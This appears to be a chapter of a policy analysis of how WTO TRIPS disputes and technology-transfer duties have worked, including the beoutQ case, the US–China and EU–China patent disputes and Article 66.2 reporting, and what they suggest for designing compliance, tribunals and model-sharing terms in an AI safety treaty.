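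Saudi Arabia cut all ties with Qatar in June 2017. Soon after, a pirate service called beoutQ began showing the sports channels of the Qatari company beIN under the beoutQ logo. Saudi measures prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to sue. Saudi prosecutors took no criminal action, although Qatar produced evidence that people in Saudi Arabia ran the service.

In June 2020 the panel found breaches on both counts and then considered whether security interests excused them. It accepted that the break in relations was an emergency, and that keeping beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers could plausibly serve a policy of ending all contact with Qatar. But it found no plausible link between that policy and the failure to prosecute the pirates. Prosecutors could have charged beoutQ's operators without dealing with Qatar, and the piracy also harmed football leagues from other countries.

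Qatar had therefore won a claim about how a law was applied, which Fukunaga's analysis suggests is rare. The facts resembled those in the Greek case, since the piracy came from one conspicuous broadcaster rather than thousands of stalls. The panel also did not have to decide how many prosecutions were enough, because there had been none.

The ruling changed little. BeoutQ had gone off the air in 2019. Saudi Arabia appealed in July 2020, when the Appellate Body could no longer hear cases, and Qatar dropped the dispute in 2022 after the two governments had reconciled.

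The United States takes a broader view of security than that panel did. Abbott (2025) recounts in *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World* that when other members challenged its tariffs on steel and aluminium, the United States relied on national security instead of trying to show that the tariffs complied with ordinary WTO rules. A panel rejected that defence in December 2022, but the United States appealed, which left the panel's report without legal force. Abbott observes that the rules do not matter much if the mere mention of security puts a measure beyond them.

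### Appeals that nobody can hear

WTO members fill seats on the Appellate Body by consensus, so a single objection keeps a seat empty. The United States began objecting before the body lost its quorum in December 2019 and has objected every time since. In July 2026 it did so for the hundredth time, as Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported. About 130 members support the proposal to start filling the seats.

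The United States complains that the Appellate Body made new rules that governments had never agreed to. USTR argues that the limits on the Appellate Body's role protect American sovereignty by keeping the United States from being bound by rules that Congress has not approved. Other governments can answer that somebody has to interpret words such as "reasonable", and that the losing side will always see an interpretation as a new rule.

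Under WTO rules, members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. Because the Appellate Body is not functioning, a government that loses can block adoption by appealing. A deadline for complying applies only after adoption, and the winning government can retaliate only if the loser misses that deadline. Lawyers call this appealing into the void. The United States did it again in February 2026, after losing a case about tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). At the meeting where it appealed, it also blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time.

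In 2020, some governments set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants agree in advance to send appeals against one another to arbitrators and to accept the result. The EU, China, Japan, Brazil and Canada take part, but the United States and India do not. The first award, in 2022, concerned Colombian duties on European frozen fries, and in late 2025 Colombia told other members that it had changed the procedures at fault. The arrangement works only among governments that want binding rulings, because it doesn't bind those that stay out.

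The breakdown also offers a rough test of how much adjudication matters. If governments had kept their intellectual property laws only because they feared WTO cases, some should have begun to repeal them after 2019. Abbott sees no such collapse. National laws are slow to change, many other trade agreements repeat the TRIPS standards, and members notified 116 laws and regulations to the Council for TRIPS in 2024 alone. Abbott concludes that the standards have become a kind of common law that could outlive the WTO. That is persuasive for statutes, but a country can keep a patent law and spend less on applying it, and the notifications would not show that.

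Bilateral pressure is partly replacing rulings. In April 2026, USTR said it still had concerns about Indonesia's compliance with a WTO ruling on food imports, and looked forward to Indonesia carrying out its promises in a trade agreement it had signed with the United States that February. A similar American agreement with Malaysia has no tribunal. Each side may act under its own law if it thinks the other has broken a promise, and either can leave on 180 days' notice.

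### A tribunal for AI disputes

This record suggests that an AI treaty's tribunal would work best when the complaint is about written law, the accused state fears retaliation, and a few years' delay does little harm. That is an inference from trade disputes, but the reasons behind it are not specific to trade.

A tribunal could readily find that a party had passed no testing law, or had set a threshold that the treaty does not allow. It would struggle with a complaint that a party's testers were too few or too timid. Negotiators could help by writing requirements that a judge can count. If the treaty required two inspections a year at every declared data centre, a party that carried out one would plainly be in breach. The drawback is that governments would do only what the number required, as Fukunaga foresaw for piracy rates.

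Delay would be a greater problem under an AI treaty than it was under TRIPS. India took almost three years from the first complaint to pass its new law, and in that time drug companies lost some legal certainty. A forbidden training run could finish in months, and an order that only required the government to comply in future would let it keep the model. To prevent that, a tribunal would need the power to halt training while it heard the case and to have the model's weights sealed or destroyed afterwards. No WTO panel has these powers. Even if a tribunal did, rival governments would have to trust that no copies remained.

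A security exception in an AI safety treaty would be harder to limit than the one in the Saudi case. The link between football piracy and national defence was weak, whereas a government could plausibly connect almost any large data centre with its armed forces. If a judge asked for proof, the government would probably say it was secret. Negotiators could list the sites that each party may withhold, or cap their number, so that the parties argue about exemptions before ratification instead of during a crisis.

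Negotiators of an AI safety treaty would also have to decide who appoints the judges. If every party must consent to each appointment, as at the WTO, a party that expects to lose can shut down the court by blocking appointments. The treaty could instead keep judges in office until their successors are appointed, or let an outside body fill any seat left empty for ninety days. The United States and China might refuse such terms, but each would then at least learn, before making any concessions, how far the other meant to be bound.

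## How the United States, the European Union and China have dealt with one another

Most governments that the United States has pressed over intellectual property could do little to hurt it in return, but China can, because many American farmers and manufacturers depend on selling there. China has exchanged complaints, tariffs and promises with the United States and the European Union for two decades. These disputes are the most relevant evidence from TRIPS on whether pressure works between powers that can hurt each other.

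### Joining without extra time

China became the WTO's 143rd member in December 2001. Developing countries among the WTO's founding members received years of extra time to apply TRIPS, but China agreed to apply the whole agreement from the day it joined. It had already overhauled its copyright law in October 2001, according to *Third Amendment to the Chinese Copyright Law* (2024).

The other members had strong leverage before China joined, because they could refuse it entry until its laws satisfied them. They could read those laws in advance but not observe how police and judges would apply them. After China joined, they had to bring complaints case by case.

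### How many pirated discs make a crime

The United States brought its main TRIPS case against China, DS362, in April 2007. It said that levels of counterfeiting and piracy in China were unacceptably high, but it challenged the wording of Chinese rules. Fukunaga argues that the United States deliberately avoided claims about how officials applied the law or whether remedies worked, because such claims are hard to win.

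The most important claim was about China's thresholds for prosecuting piracy and counterfeiting, such as 500 copies of a DVD or about $7,000 worth of counterfeit goods. TRIPS requires criminal penalties for wilful infringement "on a commercial scale", and the United States argued that the thresholds let smaller businesses infringe without being prosecuted.

The panel decided that "commercial scale" means the usual size of business for a particular product in a particular market. If an ordinary DVD seller stocked 300 discs, a pirate with 400 would be operating on a commercial scale, and China would have to treat that as a crime. If the usual stock were 5,000, the same pirate might fall below the standard. The United States had supplied press articles and figures from police raids, but no evidence of what was usual in Chinese markets, so the panel rejected its claim as unproven, without finding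 that the thresholds complied with TRIPS.

*Parties Accept WTO Dispute Settlement Report On China IP Protection* (Mara, 2009) quotes the law professor Joost Pauwelyn calling the lack of American evidence "pretty stunning". The test is also awkward for lawmakers. In the American Society of International Law's *WTO Panel Report on Consistency of Chinese Intellectual Property Standards*, the trade lawyer James Mendenhall points out that a government using thresholds might need a separate one for every product.

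The United States won its claim about censored works. China denied copyright to works that its censors prohibited, so their authors could not stop pirates from copying them. The panel held that a state can ban a work but must still protect its copyright.

The claim about border measures succeeded only in part. Chinese customs officers could give seized counterfeits to charities, sell them to the trademark owner, auction them after removing the fake trademark, or destroy them. The panel objected to the auctions because, under TRIPS, removing the trademark is normally not enough. It rejected the argument that China's rules prevented officers from destroying goods. It added that officers need not use this power, although TRIPS requires governments to give it to them.

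Both governments claimed victory. China had until 20 March 2010 to comply, and it amended its copyright law on 26 February and its customs rules on 17 March, though the United States did not immediately agree that this was enough (Mara, *China Tells WTO*, 2010). The new copyright law did not change the censorship rules (Orrick, *China's Copyright Law Amendments Broaden Scope of Copyright Protection*, 2010). Around the same time, the American copyright industry group IIPA complained that changes to the criminal law were apparently "not even on the drawing board". China had changed the rules on which it lost but kept the criminal thresholds, which the United States had failed to show violated TRIPS.

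### Tariffs on $370 billion of goods

By 2018 the United States was more concerned about technology transfer. American companies said that Chinese officials pressed them to hand technology to local partners in return for permission to operate. Officials could apply this pressure in conversation, without a written rule that a WTO panel could review.

The United States and the EU nevertheless found some written rules to challenge. The United States brought case DS542 in March 2018, and the EU brought DS549 in June. Under Chinese regulations, a foreign company that licensed technology to a Chinese firm had to accept liability if using the technology infringed someone else's rights. It also could not bargain for ownership of the Chinese firm's improvements. Chinese licensors could negotiate both points. Another rule let a joint venture keep using its foreign partner's technology after their contract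 had ended.

China repealed the main disputed provisions in March 2019 and passed a foreign investment law that forbids officials to force technology transfer. The United States then suspended its case and let it lapse, and the EU never took its own complaint, DS549, to a panel, so no WTO panel ruled on either.

China made these changes during a tariff war. USTR had concluded in 2018 that China forced technology transfer, stole trade secrets through hacking, discriminated in licensing and funded strategic purchases of American companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), the United States imposed tariffs of 7.5 to 25 percent on about $370 billion of Chinese imports, and China retaliated against $110 billion of American trade. Some experts had thought that Chinese practices were too pervasive for the WTO to correct one case at a time, and some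 practices fell outside WTO rules.

China challenged the tariffs, and in September 2020 a panel found that those on about $250 billion of goods broke WTO rules. The United States had argued that the tariffs defended public morals against theft and unfair competition, but the panel said the US had not shown how. AFP's *WTO 'completely inadequate' on China trade violations* (2020) quoted Robert Lighthizer, then US Trade Representative, as replying that the WTO "provides no remedy for such misconduct". The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case, so the ruling never took effect.

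### Two kinds of promise in the Phase One deal

In January 2020, the United States and China signed the Phase One agreement, a partial truce in their trade war. It has chapters on intellectual property and technology transfer, which are separate from its better-known targets for Chinese purchases of American goods.

In the intellectual property chapter, China promised stronger protection for trade secrets, including against hacking and leaks by officials. If a company shows, for example, that a competitor had access to its formula and used one that was materially the same, the competitor must now prove that it did not steal the formula. China also promised longer patents on medicines when its patent office caused unreasonable delays. In the technology chapter, it promised not to require or pressure companies, formally or informally, to transfer technology, although it denied having done so.

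The enforcement chapter does not provide for judges. Officials have 90 days to settle a complaint, after which the complaining government may take "proportionate" action. If the other government thinks the action was in bad faith, its remedy is to leave the agreement. Each government can therefore judge its own complaint, restrained mainly by the risk of losing the deal.

The purchase targets were easier to check. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it had in 2017. It met about 60 percent of its commitments on goods, and 57 percent overall, counting the 2017 baseline. The Congressional Research Service attributes the shortfall partly to the pandemic and partly to Chinese efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy. The precise targets made the shortfall obvious but did not prevent it. Some observers thought the purchases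 let China avoid harder questions about its industrial policy.

China did more to change its statutes. In 2020 it amended its patent, copyright and criminal laws, though it had begun the copyright reform about a decade earlier. American complaints now concern the scope and application of these laws. For example, China can delay approval of a generic drug for nine months while the parties dispute a patent. C4IP, an American group that campaigns for strong patents, objects in its submission, *2026 China WTO Compliance Report* (2026), that this is much shorter than the American limit of 30 months and that the system does not cover biological medicines. C4IP accepts that TRIPS does not require such a system, so a weak version could breach Phase One without breaching TRIPS.

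In its 2025 review, USTR found that China had not implemented, or had only partly implemented, a number of its Phase One commitments on intellectual property, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Trade Representative Releases 2025 Special 301 Report* (2025). On 24 October 2025, USTR (2025) opened an investigation into China's compliance with the whole Phase One agreement. In its next review, in April 2026, USTR raised concerns about how China was carrying out the amended laws and whether officials would treat foreigners fairly. It was concerned partly because Xi Jinping had referred to an intellectual property path with "Chinese characteristics", according to China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026).

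The think tank ITIF goes further in its *Comments to USTR Section 301 China's Implementation of POA Commitments* (2025), accusing China of continuing to force technology transfer and of economic espionage. *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal* (Wang, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the American charge of non-compliance in February 2026 and told Washington to "not shift blame". No neutral body has decided who is right. As of May 2026, USTR had not announced a finding.

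The United States may also have weakened its own leverage by keeping most of the 2018 tariffs after signing the deal and, in 2024, raising tariffs on some goods by a further 25 to 100 percent. China could therefore expect little relief from complying more fully, although it might still have feared harsher measures if it didn't.

### Orders not to sue abroad

The EU's largest dispute with China concerned standard-essential patents, which cover inventions that a product must use to meet a technical standard such as 5G. Their owners usually promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, but owners and phone makers often disagree about what price is fair.

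A European patent owner might ask for €2 a phone while a Chinese manufacturer offers €0.50, a difference of €75 million a year on 50 million phones. The manufacturer might then ask a Chinese court to set a worldwide price, while the owner sues in Germany to stop sales there. From 2020, Chinese courts in several such cases issued anti-suit injunctions, which ordered patent owners not to pursue lawsuits abroad. In a case between Xiaomi and the American company InterDigital, a court in Wuhan set a penalty of one million yuan a day for violating the order, or roughly $50 million over a year. A patent owner under such an order loses much of its bargaining power.

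The EU complained to the WTO in February 2022, in case DS611. China denied having any such policy, and the EU had no statute to quote, so it relied on five court orders and on the support they had received from the Supreme People's Court and the standing committee of China's legislature. The panel accepted that these amounted to an unwritten rule that Chinese courts would probably keep applying.

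But the panel found that the orders did not breach the patent rules in TRIPS. It thought TRIPS required China only to give patent owners the required rights on its own territory, which China had done. China lost only on transparency, because it had not published the Xiaomi decision or answered a European question about its rules. The United States, a third party in the case, argued for a narrower duty to publish. China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026), a specialist's blog post, says that this position went against more than thirty years of American efforts to make China more transparent.

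The EU and China had agreed in 2023 to send any appeal to arbitrators, and both appealed. In July 2025 the arbitrators reversed the panel on the main question. They based their award, *China – Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights* (WTO, 2025), on the first sentence of Article 1.1, under which members "shall give effect to" TRIPS.

The panel had read those words as a duty to implement the agreement at home, but the arbitrators read them as a continuing duty to make it work. They accepted that patents are territorial and that each member runs its own system, but reasoned that these systems could not function if one member could stop patent owners from using another's. They concluded that a member must carry out TRIPS "without frustrating" the protection that other members provide on their own territory. On that reading, the Chinese policy interfered with owners' rights to exclude unlicensed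 users and to negotiate licences.

China had replied that an order against one litigant leaves that litigant's foreign patents intact and at most temporarily reduces its incentive to use them. The arbitrators insisted that they were interpreting an existing duty, not adding one. But South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) argues that the award goes beyond the text and could threaten legitimate public-interest measures. Trimble's *The WTO TRIPS Agreement and Conflict-of-Laws Rules in Intellectual Property Cases* (2025) warns that the reasoning could extend to many other rules on cross-border lawsuits, but notes that the award binds only China and the EU.

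### A policy withdrawn "to the extent that it ever existed"

China told the WTO that its Supreme People's Court had withdrawn the antisuit policy in a notice of 23 September 2025, two months after the award. China did not admit that the policy had existed, according to ip fray's *China withdrew antisuit policy 'to the extent that it ever existed'* (2026). The European Commission said it would keep monitoring Chinese courts because the policy was unwritten, according to EU Reporter's *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU, China announces withdrawal* (2026).

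The China IPR post reported that ordinary searches of the court's websites in April 2026 did not turn up the notice, and that some official materials still described the orders favourably. It reported no known new orders since the award, but they seem to have stopped much earlier. *Chinese SEP Practices Under WTO Challenge*, by the intellectual property consultancy Rouse, found no sign of any after the EU filed its complaint in February 2022.

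Chinese courts continued to set worldwide prices. In 2023 a court in Chongqing set global licence terms between the phone maker Oppo and Nokia, over Nokia's objections. The EU began a second case, DS632, in January 2025. China blocked the first request for a panel, but WTO members established one on 19 March 2026. According to C4IP, the panel's members had been appointed by July 2026, and the case was still pending in September.

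The EU argues that Chinese courts may not set prices for European patents unless both sides consent. Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel* raises two objections. The first is that EU courts themselves sometimes rule on whether a company has infringed a foreign patent, and some European courts will ban a product unless its maker accepts a worldwide licence. The EU could answer that the patent owner chose to sue in those cases, whereas Nokia was a defendant in China. The second is that Nokia and similar companies have already promised to license on fair terms, so a manufacturer may be entitled to ask a court what that promise means.

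European courts have also issued orders that protect their proceedings from foreign interference, and in April 2026 China's State Council issued regulations to counter foreign claims of jurisdiction, according to ip fray's *China issues regulations countering foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

### China as a patent owner

China's government says it has always carried out TRIPS in good faith, though imperfectly, like every other country. It can point to large investments in its courts, including the specialised intellectual property courts it opened in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2014 and the tribunal it created within the Supreme People's Court in 2019 to hear technical appeals from the whole country. These reforms improved the courts' capacity, but we can't tell from the number of courts whether they treat foreigners fairly.

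Chinese companies also have more intellectual property to protect than they did in 2001. In 2019, applicants from China overtook Americans as the largest users of the international patent application system, and Huawei was the largest single applicant. Filing counts exaggerate the change because Chinese subsidies long rewarded companies for filing more applications, but the stronger companies now own patents that competitors need.

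Chinese companies have different interests in patent royalties. Xiaomi and Oppo make phones and gain from low royalties, while Huawei also collects royalties from others. In December 2024 a European court acted to keep an American court from interfering with Huawei's right to sue the American company Netgear in Europe. European patent owners had sought the same kind of protection against Chinese courts.

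### Pressure, rulings or self-interest

The order of events offers a rough test of why Chinese law and practice changed.

| Change in China | Foreign pressure beforehand | WTO ruling on the point beforehand | Who in China stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright overhaul, 2001 | Condition of WTO entry | No | Authors and publishers, as well as exporters who wanted WTO access |
| Copyright for censored works and limits on customs auctions, 2010 | American WTO case | Yes | Few groups with much influence |
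| Repeal of technology licensing rules, 2019 | American tariffs and two WTO complaints | No | Firms that wanted foreign technology, though licensees lost some protection |
| Patent, copyright and criminal law amendments, 2020 | Tariffs and the Phase One deal | No | Chinese owners of patents, copyrights and trade secrets |
| End of orders against suing abroad, about 2022 | European WTO complaint | No, the ruling came in 2025 | Patent owners such as Huawei, at the expense of some phone makers |

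Foreign pressure came before all five changes, but it was almost constant in these years, so it would have come before any change China made. The 2010 amendments are the best evidence that a ruling can get a great power to change its laws. They came just before the deadline and corrected the points on which China had lost, and those corrections had no strong supporters at home. They also required China to give up little, since the censors kept their powers.

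Self-interest explains China's 2020 laws better than the American tariffs do, because Chinese companies could also use the new protections and the copyright reform was already under way. The tariffs may still have affected when China finished the laws and what they included. The rule that lets a company shift the burden of proof in a trade-secret case seems more likely to have come from an American request than from China's own plans.

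It is harder to explain why Chinese courts stopped issuing anti-suit orders. The European complaint may have persuaded the judges to stop, or they may have found that they no longer needed the orders to set worldwide prices.

China kept its criminal thresholds after the American claim failed, and its courts still set worldwide royalties, which can help Chinese manufacturers. Pressure seems to have worked best on written rules that China lost little by changing or wanted to change anyway. To find out whether pressure also worked on enforcement, researchers would need to compare how Chinese courts treat similar claims by foreign and Chinese owners, before and after each dispute.

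### Bargaining with a rival over AI

If China and the United States behaved the same way under an AI treaty, they would publish the required laws and then argue for years about how those laws were applied. This is an inference from two decades of trade disputes, in which neither side faced a sudden military threat.

The EU obtained a ruling in DS611 because Chinese judges had put their orders in writing. A government that privately told a company to hide a training run might leave no written evidence. Negotiators could require each party to give inspectors access to instructions and records, so that a complainant would not have to infer a secret policy from its effects.

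An AI treaty could also adopt the arbitrators' reading of Article 1.1 as an explicit rule that no party may frustrate another party's safety system. Suppose one party's regulator asks a foreign company about a dangerous model the company sells there, and the company's home government forbids it to answer. Under this rule, the home government would be in breach for preventing the other party from carrying out its duties, even if it carried out all its own duties at home.

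Phase One's enforcement chapter would be a riskier model for an AI treaty. A party that suspected cheating could act after 90 days without convincing anyone else, and the accused party could respond by leaving. Under an AI treaty, that would end the limits on both sides when they trusted each other least, whereas in trade it would bring back tariffs.

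## Promises to share technology, from medicines to AI models

Most of TRIPS obliges governments to protect technology, but under Article 66.2 developed members "shall provide incentives to enterprises and institutions" in their territories to encourage technology transfer to the least developed countries (LDCs). This is the closest TRIPS comes to a commitment to share AI models, because governments promised to help pass on technology that private firms mostly own.

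### A duty to offer incentives

*Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Caminero, 2018) traces this promise to 1989, when Bangladesh, speaking for the LDCs, requested technical help, better access to technology and exemption from TRIPS duties. The written terms eventually gave LDCs most of what they wanted.

Article 66.2 is binding and has no end date, but it requires less than LDCs had hoped. A developed country's government must give its companies, universities and institutes incentives to transfer technology to LDCs, but it does not have to transfer any itself or ensure that anyone else does. TRIPS does not define "incentives" or "technology transfer", and WTO members decide for themselves whether they count as developed.

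For several years nobody checked what developed countries were doing. Bangladesh raised the duty in passing at the Council for TRIPS in September 1997 and got no immediate reply. The first reports arrived in 1999, and the WTO Secretariat found that most of them did not separate help for LDCs from help for developing countries in general. Zambia's delegate then pressed for proper monitoring, and WTO ministers agreed to it at Doha in 2001.

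The Council adopted the rules in February 2003. Developed members must file a detailed report every third year and an update in the years between. Each report must cover the incentives, the agency that offers them, the organisations that can apply and any available information on how the incentives work in practice. LDCs had wanted to know the terms on which firms transferred technology, but the European Communities replied that much of this information was confidential or not held by any government. The Council promised to review the rules after three years but had not done so when Watal and Caminero wrote.

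### What the reports contained

Suerie Moon, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, tested the reports against the treaty in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?* (2008). Moon read all 56 reports filed from 1999 to 2007, about 830 pages, and identified 292 programmes. For each programme, Moon checked whether it specifically targeted LDCs and whether it involved transferring technical skills, knowledge or equipment.

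| Programmes | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All reported | 292 | 100% |
| Targeted at any LDCs | 116 | 40% |
| Targeted at any LDCs and involving technology transfer | 84 | 29% |
| Targeted at LDCs in the WTO | 90 | 31% |
| Targeted at LDCs in the WTO and involving technology transfer | 64 | 22% |

Only about one programme in five did what Article 66.2 describes, even under Moon's generous definition, which included technical scholarships, insurance for technology firms investing in LDCs, and support for primary schools. The programmes that failed the test included a database of Spanish-language patents for Latin America, reported by Spain, and about $300 million of Australian aid for better governance, which Australia listed without saying what part involved technology. Ireland said it was not involved in technology transfer, but argued that its aid for basic needs helped countries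 benefit from others' programmes.

These percentages are shares of programmes, so a large investment fund counts the same as a short training course. Moon could not add up the money, because only half of the entries gave a figure and many of those figures covered whole aid budgets. Governments had reason to exaggerate what they did, but they also left things out. Watal and Caminero found relevant Finnish investments in LDCs that Finland had never reported.

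It is harder to tell what governments would have done without the treaty. Only one country, Sweden, attributed a programme directly to Article 66.2. Moon's *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (2011) updated the analysis and again found little evidence of significant incentives beyond business as usual. A donor can comply fully by relabelling aid it already gives, which is the problem Downs and colleagues raised about easy treaties.

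### Who is to blame for the gaps

Reporting has been patchy. Watal and Caminero calculated that the Council would have received 490 reports between 2003 and 2016 if every developed member, including each EU country, had reported every year. It received 239. This comparison is somewhat unfair to EU countries, since some may have had no national programme to add to the EU's own report. In 2025 only 13 members reported programmes, the fewest since the system began, according to the WTO Secretariat's annual transparency report.

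The LDCs' complaint has hardly changed in two decades. In its *Proposal on the Implementation of Article 66.2* (2018), the LDC Group said that many programmes still went to other countries, and that those that reached LDCs did not result in technology transfer. It asked developed members to report only incentives for LDCs and to discuss more direct methods, such as conditions in government contracts or royalties for firms that transferred technology.

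Donors answer that private firms hold most of the technology and that many aid programmes cover a whole region, so separating out the LDCs would give a misleading picture. Japan defends its training courses for patent officials by arguing that firms are more willing to bring technology to countries that protect it. That may be true, but the courses also serve Japanese patent owners, and LDCs argue that the training belongs under Article 67, the separate duty to provide technical assistance.

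Donors also complain that they get little feedback. In 2003 Bangladesh told the Council that the reports broke the new rules. The United States asked which part of its own report fell short and never got an answer. By 2018 no LDC had given the Council its assessment of whether any reported programme had worked. Watal and Caminero attribute the lack of feedback to the LDCs' small delegations, which must cover the whole WTO and several UN agencies, and conclude that the duty still rests with the donors.

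A list of acceptable incentives might help both sides. In October 2000, the WTO's General Council told the Council for TRIPS to consider drawing one up. Twenty-five years later, the G-90, a coalition of African, Caribbean, Pacific and least developed countries, was still asking for one, and specified that its version would be voluntary and non-binding. South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) supported the proposal but reported that the General Council had not decided on it in December 2025. The Council for TRIPS discussed it again in April 2026, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints* (2026).

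At the annual review in November 2026, governments described programmes ranging from cybersecurity to fish farming. According to the WTO's summary, the Secretariat presented a tool for searching the reports. The tool should make the reports easier to compare, but they will still lack any results that nobody has measured.

LDCs could in principle bring a WTO case against a developed country. Moon found that none had done so by 2008, and JURIST's *Article 66.2 of TRIPS Agreement* (2021) explains that a case would be difficult because the provision's wording is broad and a government may not control the patents or the technology. A long-standing ban on TRIPS complaints that allege a lost benefit but no breach of the rules lapsed in March 2026. An LDC might now argue that it had lost the technology it expected in return for protecting patents. However, members disagree about the lapse's legal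 effect, and an LDC that won would have little power to retaliate.

### Medicines for countries that cannot make them

Article 66.2 relies on firms to volunteer. Another part of TRIPS lets governments act without the owner's consent, and it has produced hardly more.

A compulsory licence is of little use to a country with no factory that can make the medicine. Article 31 normally requires the licensed firm to supply mainly its own domestic market, so another country could not license a firm to produce mainly for export. In 2003 WTO members waived that limit, and in 2017 they made the waiver a permanent part of TRIPS. A government that wants to use it goes through these steps:

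1. The importing country notifies the Council for TRIPS of the medicine and the quantity it needs. Unless it is an LDC, it must also show that it cannot make enough of the medicine itself.
2. If a patent covers the medicine in the importing country, that country issues a compulsory licence or announces that it will.
3. The exporting country licenses a manufacturer for that order and notifies the Council of the conditions.
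4. Before shipment, a public website gives the quantities, the destination and the features that distinguish the product.

No WTO body has to approve the order, but the WTO Secretariat's list of all notifications up to the end of 2025 has only five entries. Rwanda announced in July 2007 that it wanted to import a combination treatment for HIV, and Canada notified a licence that October. The Canadian company Apotex made the pills, and the first shipment left in September 2008, fourteen months after Rwanda's notice. The other three entries date from 2021. Bolivia and Antigua and Barbuda each said they intended to use the system, and Bolivia then requested Covid-19 vaccines, but no exporting country notified a licence to supply them.

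### The vaccine decision of 2022

In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed a much broader waiver, which would have suspended many TRIPS duties for products used against Covid-19. Members took twenty months to agree on a narrower decision, adopted in June 2022, that covers only vaccines. It confirms that eligible governments can authorise production without the patent owner's consent, lifts the limit on exports, and makes clear that the protection of clinical trial data need not be an obstacle. It expires on 17 June 2027.

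The decision gave firms legal permission but did not oblige vaccine makers to teach anyone their methods. A competent chemist can often work out how to copy a pill from the published patent and the pill itself. Vaccines are harder to copy because much of the necessary knowledge is how to grow, purify and test biological material at scale, and companies keep that secret.

At the Council's November 2026 meeting, some members called the decision late and limited, and one said that bureaucratic burdens had kept its use low. Others credited strong patent protection with the rapid development of vaccines and preferred voluntary licences and partnerships. A clear advantage of voluntary deals is that the owner can supply the know-how along with the permission, but the owner also chooses which countries to include.

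### Too burdensome, too late or unnecessary

South Centre describes the export system as practically unused and cites arguments that its requirements are too burdensome. The burden depends heavily on the size of the order. Suppose, with invented figures, that legal work, special packaging and regulatory approval cost a manufacturer $2 million. That adds $10 to each pack on an order of 200,000, but only 40 cents on an order of five million. A system that treats each small country's request separately is therefore poorly suited to the countries it was meant for.

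Delay is a better explanation for the vaccine decision. By June 2022 manufacturers had already produced billions of doses, so a new producer that still needed a factory and regulatory approval would have entered a crowded market. But delay cannot explain why countries made so little use of the export system, which had been available since 2003.

Defenders of the system can argue that countries seldom needed it. LDCs do not have to grant patents on medicines until 2033, and a manufacturer needs no export licence if the drug has no patent where it is made. The possibility of a licence may also have brought prices down. Bolivia's failed request shows that the system was needed at least once, but a single case cannot show how often other governments considered using it and gave up. South Centre wants the Council to investigate why governments do not use the system, which the Council's annual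 reviews have not done.

Exemption from patents may have been enough on its own to bring about some technology transfer. Watal and Caminero point to an Indian company that produced newer HIV medicines in Uganda after India introduced drug patents. Uganda, as an LDC, did not have to enforce such patents, which gave the company a commercial reason to produce there without a government subsidy.

### How a government can comply while nothing moves

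Suppose a developed country offers a tax credit to any firm that trains engineers in a least developed country (LDC). The firms own the technology and have no obligation to share it with the LDC, and none applies because the credit is small and the LDC has few customers. The government can still say that it has carried out Article 66.2, because it has provided an incentive. The treaty sets no minimum that would disprove this claim, and the government writes the only report.

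No country has to break the rules in this example, so the three theories of compliance explain less here than elsewhere. They do help explain why nobody fixed the duty to share technology. LDCs cannot impose costly penalties, and few groups in rich countries gain from stricter rules. Capacity was a problem mainly for the LDCs, which lacked the staff to check the reports. LDCs could withhold only their own compliance. In 2001 Zambia argued that without a technological base, LDCs might be unable to apply TRIPS on time and would need more extensions. They got the extensions, but rich countries lost little by granting them because LDC markets are small.

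Promises to share technology can be drafted better than Article 66.2. Moon contrasts it with the 1992 UN climate convention, which names the countries that must help and requires them to finance technology transfer as well as encourage it. Those terms close two of the gaps, but Moon does not show that the convention led to more technology transfer.

### Four ways to share AI

The United States and China already offer to share AI on their own terms. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and said China was willing to share its experience and products, especially with developing countries. That month, the White House published a plan to export American chips, models and software to allies. Such offers win customers and influence, and either government can withdraw its own at will.

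A treaty would turn some of these offers into duties, and compliance would probably depend on what the parties had agreed to share. Four possibilities differ enough to need separate predictions, all inferred from the TRIPS record.

| What a party shares | What the recipient gets | Can the giver take it back? | What the recipient can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights | A file that anyone can copy and run | No | Whether the file works, but not whether the developer has a better model |
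| Supervised access | Use of a model that stays on its owner's computers | Yes, at any time | Whether requests get an answer, but not easily whether the model is the full version |
| Safety methods | Tests, training techniques and monitoring tools | No, though the giver can stop sending updates | Whether the methods work on the recipient's own models |
| Benefits | Money or products, such as cheap medicines found with AI | Future payments or deliveries, yes | The amount received, if the treaty fixes one |

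Governments would probably keep a promise to release the weights of models that companies already wanted to publish. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 without any treaty, because openness suited its business. Governments would be much less likely to keep a promise to release the strongest models, because developers would lose income, security services would object, and nobody could recall the weights if they turned out to help terrorists. Compliance would probably be better if the treaty covered only models more than eighteen months old, but the recipients would benefit less.

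Even full compliance with a promise to share AI models might achieve little in a poor country. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so running it would require at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before allowing for working memory. A health ministry without such chips, or engineers to maintain them, could not run the model it received.

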